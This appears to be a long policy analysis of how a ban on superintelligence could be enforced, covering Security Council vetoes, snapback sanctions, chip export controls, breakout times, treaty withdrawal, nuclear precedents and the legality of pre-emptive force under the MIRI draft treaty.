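In the November debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI and common ways to check its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments to work towards a framework with independent oversight. These measures could provide some of the monitoring a ban needs, but he did not propose a ban, and the Secretary-General cannot order one.

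The Council is also poorly prepared to judge a violation. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies five gaps. The Council has no regular source of technical expertise on AI risks, and it considers AI inconsistently when it discusses particular countries. Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI. The Council has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39, and it has lagged behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

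The study is mainly about AI in armed conflict, but most of these gaps would hamper a ban too. Ambassadors would have no expert body of their own to interpret satellite pictures of a suspicious data centre, so they would probably rely on American or Chinese intelligence. Other members might distrust it, remembering the mistaken American evidence about Iraqi weapons that the Council heard in 2003. An agreed definition under Article 39 would also help, since members could otherwise spend the first days of a crisis arguing over whether the Council should discuss it at all.

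The study recommends repurposing existing tools, for example through regular briefings, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body. It argues that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools. That seems right, since the Council imposed inspections and sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s that were more intrusive than anything it has discussed for AI.

### Asking permanent members to hold back

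Formally removing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. The United States suggested a way around this in 1946. Its Baruch Plan proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, under which no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected a pro-American majority to use the system against it. China or Russia might make the same objection today.

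More than 120 governments have since signed a voluntary code of conduct, launched in 2015, in which they promise not to vote against credible attempts to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The pledge has little effect on how the Council votes, because China, Russia and the United States have not signed it, and France and Britain, which have, last cast a veto in 1989.

A pledge on superintelligence would face the same problem. When France first proposed veto restraint in 2013, it made an exception for a permanent member's vital interests. A government close to building superintelligence would certainly claim such an interest. Without an exception, the three governments that have refused to limit their vetoes in cases of genocide would be even less likely to sign. Public debate adds some pressure, because since 2022 the General Assembly has met to discuss every veto, usually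 within ten working days. Russia had to defend its North Korean veto there, but the debate did not bring the panel back.

### Turning to the General Assembly

When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures instead. Under a 1950 procedure called "Uniting for Peace", any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the call. A recommendation normally needs a two-thirds majority of those voting yes or no.

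The UN General Assembly took up the war in Ukraine after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on it. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, but Russia kept fighting. The same procedure worked better in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a UN force, and the two countries withdrew, though largely because the United States was refusing to support the falling pound.

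The UN General Assembly can only recommend sanctions, so governments can ignore them. In 1951 it called for an embargo on shipments of arms, oil and other strategic goods to China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. America's allies broadly complied, but the Soviet bloc kept supplying China.

A call for a chip embargo might be more effective, because so few countries make the necessary equipment. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan followed the recommendation, it would matter much less that a hundred other countries did not. A General Assembly recommendation would also give the middle powers better political cover than a treaty of their own, since two thirds of the votes cast would support them. However, a superpower could still pressure the supplier countries one by one, and the Assembly could do little to protect them.

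The procedure is even weaker on force, because it allows the Assembly to recommend military action only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not in response to a threat. A government that quietly trained a forbidden model on its own territory would probably have created only a threat until the model did damage, and military action might then come too late.

### Authorising action in advance

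The Council could also vote before any violation occurs, while the permanent members still support the ban and nobody knows who will break it. A standing resolution would state what counts as a violation and what happens next. Its wording would matter a great deal, because a promise to act later would still require another vote, which any permanent member could veto. In 2017 the Council resolved that it "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in 2022, and thirteen members voted for tighter limits, but Russia and China vetoed them.

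Sanctions on Iran had a stronger trigger. In 2015 the Council endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and it lifted its earlier sanctions in return. If any other party to the deal reported that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so under this "snapback" a veto could restore sanctions, whereas it would normally block them.

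France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned a month after the notice. Russia and China called the move invalid, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They could not block the sanctions with their votes, but they refused to recognise them, and the Council's mechanism could not make them stop trading with Iran.

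A superintelligence resolution could copy the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, with a shorter deadline. If a technical agency reported a forbidden training run, all chip sales to the country responsible would stop within a day unless the Council voted to allow them. A neutral agency would be better placed than a rival government to trigger the sanctions. In 2020 the United States tried to restore the sanctions on Iran two years after leaving the deal, and almost every other Council member denied that it still had the right. Even with a respected agency, the sanctions would have little effect if China made its own chips and sold them to the violator.

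Advance permission to use force would be much harder to get. In November 1990 the Council authorised countries to use "all necessary means" against Iraq if it had not left Kuwait by 15 January, but this applied to one known invader and a fixed date. In 2002 the Council gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, after American diplomats assured other members that the text contained no automatic trigger for war. The United States and Britain invaded four months later, claiming authority from earlier resolutions, including the one from 1990. France, Russia and many international lawyers disagreed. Governments that remember this will be reluctant to approve military action against an unnamed country at an unknown date.

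A standing resolution would be most likely to pass if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on a ban and wanted to extend it to all other countries. The Council endorsed the Iran deal within a week because the main powers had settled the terms beforehand. Russia, Britain and France could also veto the resolution, and could ask for a share in running the ban in return for their votes.

The United States and China could even let the trigger apply to themselves. Each would have to vote once, in advance, for sanctions it could not later veto. If either later tried to repeal the sanctions, the other could block it. But a superpower that had decided to build superintelligence could still declare the sanctions void, as Russia and China did over Iran. The other members would then have to choose between tolerating the violation and confronting a nuclear power.

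## How each enforcer would deal with states outside the agreement

A state that refuses to join a ban on superintelligence has no duty under international law to obey it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching rule for treaties that involve international organisations, calls this a fundamental principle. The lawyers who drafted that rule hardly disputed the principle and argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions.

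Customary law is one exception. If nearly all states follow a rule because they believe the law requires it, the rule can come to bind states that never signed a treaty. But custom usually takes years to form, and it generally doesn't bind a state that objects from the start, as a government that wanted to build superintelligence would.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined under an unlawful threat of force. The convention has no such rule for trade pressure, so enforcers could use access to chips and trade to bring in reluctant states, but not threats of invasion.

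### What each candidate can lawfully do

The United States can stop selling chips to a state outside the agreement without that state's consent. But refusing to sell chips to Brazil, for example, would not make it illegal for Brazil to train a forbidden model on chips it already had.

A joint ban by the United States and China would have the same legal limit. The MIRI draft works around it by regulating how members treat outsiders. According to MIRI's summary, members need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. Kenya, for example, could join and leave enforcement to the United States and China, as long as it did not impede them.

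The consent rule would weaken a coalition of middle powers most, because the states outside it would include the two countries with most of the AI industry. Vetoes aside, the Security Council has the best legal position, because every UN member consented to its authority by accepting the Charter.

Outsiders would also keep their rights under other treaties. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised one another access to their markets, and a ban on importing an outsider's AI services could break those promises. Countries that blocked these imports would probably rely on the organisation's national security exception. An order from the Security Council would give them a firmer defence, because it would override trade agreements.

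### Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

A country outside the agreement can weaken a ban without building superintelligence itself. MIRI notes that members might secretly move research there, and that its companies could undercut rivals that have to pay for inspections. Members would also have to spend money monitoring it. MIRI proposes making it worthwhile to join and putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

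Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for uses such as medicine. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. The United States and China would do much of the early work, so a small country that joined later would pay less.

The first penalty is a refusal to sell AI chips to outsiders. Under Article VI of the draft, members may normally buy these chips from one another, but even between members, a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of both council members, because a country might otherwise join, build up its chip factories and leave.

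Article VI also covers advanced chips unrelated to AI. The draft's definition includes any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in phones and laptops. Members could sell these to outsiders only if the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. A holdout could therefore lose supplies that its whole economy needed, a much heavier penalty than losing AI chips.

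The draft is less strict about remote access. Outsiders could still rent supervised chips in member countries and use existing AI models over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could stop both. If it didn't, access to computing would be a weak reason to join, because outsiders would already have much of it. MIRI also suggests banning imports of outsiders' AI services, so their companies could not profit from skipping the safety rules.

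The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good precedent for combining rewards with trade penalties. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and members later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every UN member eventually joined. But companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a government that wants superintelligence would not accept a medical AI as a replacement.

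### Keeping researchers from helping outsiders

The MIRI draft also bars members from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research, wherever it takes place. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move to an outside country to continue such work, and wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling there. The coalition would pay for safer research jobs for people who had lost theirs.

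This is worth trying because few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But one person can do a lot of damage. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took designs for uranium centrifuges home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme.

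A country that is behind may gain more from the leader's ideas than from its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country six months behind the leader and finds that 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. That figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement, but it suggests that limits on publishing and hiring could slow an outsider considerably. Such limits would not take back what researchers have already published.

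### The chip supply chain as a barrier

A state outside the agreement that could not buy AI chips would struggle to make them, because few companies supply the machines, processors and memory. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. An outside state's existing stock would also shrink as chips wore out.

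The barrier depends heavily on China, because a state outside the agreement might otherwise buy Huawei chips, which are worse than Nvidia's but good enough for a training run at the draft's limit.

Smuggling is a risk under any enforcer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough to fill fourteen clusters of that size.

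### How long a violator would need

An H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, while a cluster of 10,000 would need about three days.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
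| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take two years to reach the limit, assuming 50% utilisation and a less precise form of arithmetic that runs twice as fast. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach it in 28 hours.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would break the ban but would not by itself produce a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computation would. Building one could therefore take much longer than three days. If it required 10^26 FLOP, a violator with 10,000 chips would need ten months.

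The draft's procedures are slow compared with a three-day run. A member has 24 hours to admit inspectors, in which time 10,000 chips could finish a third of the work. It has five days to answer a formal inquiry, by which time the run could be over. A state outside the agreement has neither duty, and it can refuse the council's requests for information.

The Security Council has been slower still when it had to consider force. It imposed an embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, but took almost four months to authorise military action. In that time, 10,000 chips could complete about forty runs at the draft's limit. In 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after a nuclear test, but that was three years and nine months after the country had announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council's quick responses followed an invasion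 and an explosion, and a forbidden training run might produce no such visible event until it was too late.

Enforcers would therefore have to act when a country acquires the chips, not when it starts training. They would have some time while the country builds a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre project so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale project will take twelve. But 10,000 H100s need only about 15 megawatts, so a violator could probably install them faster, perhaps in an existing industrial building.

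### Better algorithms and the limits of denial

Better training methods shorten breakout time even if a violator gets no more chips. If the threefold yearly improvement continues, three years from now the cluster of 10,000 chips could finish in eleven days a job that would take it ten months today.

Chip failures would only partly offset these efficiency gains. If a fifth of an outsider's chips failed each year, about half would be left after three years, but with methods 27 times as efficient, they could do about fourteen times the work of the original cluster. An isolated country would probably improve its methods more slowly, since the threefold yearly trend comes from thousands of well-equipped researchers sharing ideas. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage in computing power.

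*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the level of computation at which the policy stops working. For an enforcer that relies on finding data centres, that point is probably somewhere between 10,000 chips, which are fairly easy to find, and 100, which are not. At the threefold rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. The enforcer would then have to rely on informers or stop the research that was reducing the number of chips needed.

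The threat from an outsider would increase as its stock of chips grew. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that starts six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has halted. After two years of a pause, it would need less than six months, assuming its computing power doubles every six months. Denying the outsider chips would slow that growth, which is probably the best argument for starting export controls before a ban rather than after a violation.

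### Leaving the agreement

Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The wording comes from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the conditions are much stricter. A member must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time, it must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment into approved custody abroad or make them permanently unusable.

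A member has to obey a treaty until its withdrawal takes effect and has no further duties under it afterwards, so the coalition has to collect the chips during the notice period. Article XV adds that a former member can still face Protective Actions, including military ones, if it works towards superintelligence. This clause mainly commits the remaining members not to retaliate against whoever carries out an attack. It cannot oblige the former member to accept one.

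A government leaving the agreement to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips first. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was quitting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and the next month it announced that it needed only one more day's notice to leave. The UN does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea has acted as if it were outside the treaty ever since.

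Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest measures that would not need the departing state's help. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several members to keep working, or members could keep important data centres in third countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes revoking a chip's licence or making the chip deactivate itself if its owner breaks the rules. These measures would be far more effective than a promise to surrender hardware. But they would let a rival shut down a country's hospitals and banks if those ran on the same chips. Secure versions may also take years to develop.

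Finke argues for a shorter notice period of four months, less than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The concern is that an outsider might acquire enough chips to draw level with the leading members, who would need time to leave and stay ahead. This makes sense if members have no reliable way to stop the outsider. But it would also make the ban easier to abandon, since one secret data centre could send every major power back into the race. Twelve months is better for a ban that has to last, provided the coalition can stop outsiders.

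Iran may soon use the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported that a senior member of parliament had questioned the treaty's relevance after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Eight days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). MIRI cites the sabotage of Iran's programme as an example of how to deal with a violator. But if the attacks lead Iran to leave the treaty, inspectors will lose their legal right to visit its sites.

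### What pressure achieved against the nuclear holdouts

Other countries put very different levels of effort into stopping India, Pakistan and Israel, the three nuclear powers that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and seven supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the United States later stopped providing fuel for an Indian power station, France took over. India tested again in 1998, and the United States and Japan imposed sanctions. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help after the September 11 attacks. In 2008, 34 years after India's first test, the Nuclear Suppliers Group let it buy reactors and fuel, one of the main benefits of membership in the Non-Proliferation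 Treaty, without joining the treaty or giving up its bombs.

Pakistan faced more pressure. In 1978, after American lobbying, France abandoned a deal to supply it with a plutonium plant, but Pakistan was already working on uranium centrifuges. The United States cut off most aid in 1990 and withheld fighter jets that Pakistan had paid for. After India's 1998 tests, President Clinton offered Pakistan aid if it did not test its own bombs, but it tested them within weeks.

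Israel faced the least pressure from the United States, which never imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme. American scientists visited the reactor at Dimona during the 1960s, but Israel hid the underground plant that separated plutonium. In 1969 President Nixon stopped pressing Israel to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the understanding that it would not test a weapon or announce that it had one.

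Inducements worked better than sanctions on North Korea, at least for a while. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Neither reactor was finished. By the end of 2017 UN sanctions covered most of the country's exports, but North Korea kept building weapons.

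These cases suggest that denying supplies can delay a determined government and raise its costs, but will rarely make it give up. Pressure worked much better on South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection. It failed most clearly when another country replaced the missing supplies or when the enforcer wanted something else from the violator. A joint American and Chinese ban would make replacement supplies less likely, but either government could still overlook a useful ally's data centre.

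Governments also remember what happened to countries that disarmed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia has since invaded it. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. A country asked to surrender its chips would want a firmer guarantee than Ukraine or Libya got.

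### How the candidates compare

| Enforcer | Legal reach over outsiders | Leverage | Speed | Inducements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own export and sanctions laws, but no power to impose a treaty | American chip design, allied suppliers, the dollar and military protection | Days, if the president decides to act | Chips, trade and protection, which a later president could withdraw |
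| United States and China | Treaty binds members only | Both main chip supply chains and the two largest economies | Days if both agree, but either can block action | Supervised computing, lower monitoring costs and access to both markets |
| Treaty coalition | Treaty binds members only | Lithography machines, memory and chemicals, if the supplier countries join | Probably weeks, unless members agree on automatic penalties | A vote on the rules, shared computing and trade among members |
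| UN Security Council | Nearly every state, through the UN Charter | Whatever its members are willing to enforce | Four or five days for sanctions on Iraq and North Korea, but a veto stops everything | Few of its own, apart from lifting sanctions |

The United States and China together could offer and withhold more than any other enforcer. They would be weaker at persuading countries whose objection was political. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. Cheap computing would not satisfy countries with a similar complaint about a two-power council, but a vote might, which only the wider coalition offers.

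### Whether states that understood the danger would join

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that many states would have to be forced into a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments that understood the threat would want to join a ban and help enforce it. They think people who expect countries to cheat are picturing a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think death is close to certain, so a leader who knew the real odds would have no reason to cheat.

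They accept that some leaders might not be convinced. In that case, they want the major powers to announce clearly that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. Even a sceptical leader would then hesitate to try it.

The argument gives a government that accepts its view of the odds good reason not to build superintelligence, but less reason to join a particular treaty. India campaigned for nuclear disarmament for decades while refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government could fear superintelligence and still refuse to let American and Chinese inspectors into its data centres. It might also stay out to save money, since other countries' enforcement would protect it.

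Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that building superintelligence would itself kill everyone. If they are right, a country as cautious as North Korea has been could still cause the catastrophe.

Widespread fear of superintelligence would also let a holdout demand payment for joining. North Korea obtained fuel oil by agreeing to stop producing plutonium. A government with 10,000 chips could ask for far more from countries that believed one training run might kill their people, even if it never meant to start one. Enforcers could discourage this by publishing the same terms for everyone in advance and offering nothing extra to latecomers. They would then have to refuse the kind of exception that the Nuclear Suppliers Group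 made for India.

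## Who may authorise force

If trade pressure fails, an enforcer may want to sabotage or bomb a data centre. The United Nations Charter rarely allows that. Under Article 2(4), members may not use or threaten force against another state, so even an ultimatum that threatens bombing needs a legal basis.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the prohibition on the use of force. A government can consent to foreign military action on its territory, the Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack. A country that is secretly building superintelligence will not consent, and any permanent member of the Council can veto authorisation. An enforcer that needed to act quickly would therefore probably claim self-defence.

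Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this to mean that a state must wait until it is attacked. Others think a state still has an older right to strike first when an attack is about to happen.

### Imminent attacks and future dangers

The older right of self-defence goes back to a dispute over a steamboat, the *Caroline*. In 1837 American sympathisers used the boat to carry men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December, a force from Canada crossed the border, drove off the crew and set it on fire. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Nuremberg judges applied the same test in 1946, when they rejected Germany's claim that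 it had invaded Norway to prevent an Allied landing.

The *Caroline* test allows a state to shoot down bombers that are on their way, but not to bomb a neighbour's factory because the neighbour might build bombers there and use them in five years. Official language often blurs this difference. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States promised to act "preemptively" even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, which most lawyers would call prevention. *Pre-emptive Action* (2004), by the AIV and CAVV, two bodies that advise the Dutch government, begins by distinguishing pre-emptive action from anticipatory self-defence.

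The invasion of Iraq made the dispute urgent. In September 2003 Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that states claiming a right to act without the Security Council posed "a fundamental challenge" to the principles behind world peace, as Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, recalled in *When is it right to fight?*. Annan appointed a panel, including Evans, to study the matter. Its report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), accepted that a threatened state may act if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it, and the response is proportionate. If the threat was more distant, the panel wanted governments to take their evidence to the Council. It reasoned that allowing one state to attack on its own judgement of a future threat would mean allowing every state to do so.

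### Whether a training run could be an armed attack

Corn and Jensen consider China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI as a source of economic and military advantage, not about a machine that might kill everyone, so their conclusion does not settle whether developing superintelligence would count as such an attack.

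A training run takes place on the builder's own territory and injures nobody while it is under way. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their scale and effects. Training a model is not a use of force at all, although a superintelligence that killed everyone would have greater effects than any war. The builder may also have no wish to hurt anyone, so a reckless government would be more like the owner of a factory about to leak poison than like an invader.

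The best argument for stretching the law is that some lawyers consider an attack imminent when the victim has its last real chance to prevent it, even if the attack is still some way off. That reading suits superintelligence, because it may be too late to act once training is finished. But the enforcer would also have to show that the particular training run was likely to produce a superintelligence. Exceeding the MIRI draft's limit would be poor evidence of that, since companies have trained dozens of larger models without catastrophe. The draft sets its limit low for safety, so a country could break the ban long before it posed an imminent threat.

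A plea of necessity, under which a state may break some duties to escape a grave and imminent peril, would not help much either. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker outside its territorial waters, to burn off the oil, and the UN's International Law Commission later cited this as a case of necessity. But the Commission's rules do not let necessity excuse aggression against another state.

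Sabotage is easier to defend in law. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting an AI project's training data would probably not amount to a use of force. The sabotage could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced a government over matters that government is entitled to decide for itself. They emphasise the saboteur's purpose. This is a problem for an enforcer, whose purpose is to dictate what another government may build. A state can sometimes justify such measures as a response to an earlier breach, but a country outside the treaty has not breached it.

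### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues try to solve these problems by having members agree in advance. In the first clause of Article XII of their proposed treaty, members declare that superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all, and that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require pre-emptive action. Members can promise one another to read the Charter that way, but the Charter prevails over other treaties, so Article XII would not legalise an attack that the Charter forbids.

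The second clause lets any member act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working on superintelligence or is about to start. Members could therefore act much earlier than under Webster's test, which requires an imminent attack. The clause covers breaches of the rules on chips, research and training. Since a builder's intentions don't matter under the draft, a company with harmless aims could become a target if it exceeded the training limits.

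The draft does not define credible evidence or require a vote before an attack. Scher and colleagues hope its dispute procedure is quick enough that members will wait for a ruling, but acknowledge that no agreement can make them wait. If nearly every country joined, more than 190 governments would have this permission to attack. India could cite it to justify attacking a Pakistani data centre without consulting Washington or Beijing.

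Under the draft, a member should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before it uses force, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. A training run that takes three days is always time-sensitive, so the softer measures would mostly apply to slower violations, such as stockpiling chips.

The third clause permits cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military action against AI hardware and the facilities that directly enable AI development. The fourth requires members to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is a loose standard for attacks on data centres, which may also serve hospitals and banks. The fifth prohibits annexation, permanent occupation, and the use of a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change or seizing resources.

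Cyprus shows how a limit on the purpose of intervention can fail. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone if they could not act together, but only to restore the constitutional order the treaty had set up. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and still has troops on the island.

The sixth clause requires a public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, at the start "or as soon as security permits". A public list of targets would let other governments check whether the attacker had kept to its stated purpose. The requirement suits air strikes much better than sabotage, because a saboteur who announces a piece of malware can seldom use it again.

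Under the seventh clause, a Protective Action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its equipment, or the attacker decides the threat is over. The United States and China can each veto the Coalition Technical Body's decisions, so either could probably block a certificate that would end its own campaign.

In the eighth and most unusual clause, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or respond with reprisals or sanctions, apparently even when the target is on their own territory. The promise covers only actions that meet the article's conditions, and a government under attack would almost certainly say that the attack did not meet them.

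A non-party state has not made that promise, and other states cannot make it on its behalf. If coalition aircraft bombed its data centre, it could treat the strike as an armed attack, fight back in self-defence and call on its allies, some of which might be treaty members. China, for example, has a 1961 treaty obligation to help North Korea if another state attacks it. If China had also joined the ban and the United States bombed a North Korean data centre, China would owe North Korea military help and the United States restraint. Article XII can therefore reduce the risk of retaliation between members, but not the risk of war with a non-party, which is the most likely target.

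The council reviews every Protective Action. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions in return. But the two founding members decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

MIRI's other version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, replaces the two-member council with one of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on it but no vetoes, and a majority could decide most matters. This council could rule against the United States or China. It would be even more useful if it voted before an attack whenever there was time, since a later review cannot undo the damage or the deaths.

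### Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in *Time* in March 2023. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for a shutdown of all large training runs, a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone could use, and immediate multinational agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, governments should be willing to destroy the rogue data centre by air strike.

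People often quote the air strikes in Yudkowsky's article without mentioning the international agreement they were meant to enforce. He was asking governments to enforce a rule that also applied to their own laboratories, not inviting individuals to attack AI companies. But he also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. The MIRI draft contains no such statement, though its authors want members to keep limited air strikes available as a last resort.

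The main criticism is that such an agreement would legitimise attacks based on suspicion. A commenter on a forum copy of the article called it "an unprecedented sanctioning of force" and pointed out that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a treaty to bomb suspected reactors. Scher and colleagues accept that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They prefer to state it because a clear threat deters better and a treaty can then limit how members carry it out.

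This answer is fairly convincing for governments that would use force anyway. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without a treaty authorising it, and it would be better if such attacks had rules. The answer is less convincing for the many governments that have never considered bombing a neighbour's laboratory and would now have a justification for doing so.

### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

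The record on nuclear and other weapons programmes gives some idea of how preventive force works in practice.

| Action | Authority | Quality of the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 7 June 1981 | None; Israel claimed self-defence | Found the right building, but experts still dispute how close Iraq was to a bomb |
| UN inspectors disarm Iraq, 1991–1998 | Security Council | Before the 1991 war, Western agencies had missed most of Iraq's uranium enrichment |
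| The United States and Britain bomb Iraq, 16–19 December 1998 | No new resolution; they cited earlier ones | Overestimated the weapons Iraq still had |
| The United States and its allies invade Iraq, March 2003 | No new resolution; they cited earlier ones | Wrong about active weapons programmes |
| Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges, around 2009–2010 | None; no government has admitted it | Detailed enough to target the machinery of one plant |
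| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | None; they claimed self-defence | Located the main plants, though US intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb |
| The United States and Israel go to war with Iran, 28 February 2026 | None from the Security Council | Good enough to find Iran's leaders, though one strike reportedly hit a girls' school |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the reactor had started operating, which avoided spreading radioactive material. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions.

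The strike destroyed the reactor but did not end Iraq's interest in a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without firm political support, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret programme. Inspectors kept visiting declared sites through the 1980s while Iraq tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was much closer to a bomb than most governments realised.

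Disarmament after that war was far more thorough. The Council made it a condition of the ceasefire and kept an embargo in place to enforce it. Inspectors uncovered the secret enrichment effort, dismantled the nuclear programme and supervised the destruction of most of the declared chemical weapons. But Iraq had also destroyed some weapons secretly in 1991 and could not prove they were gone. An AI developer could have the same trouble proving it had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.

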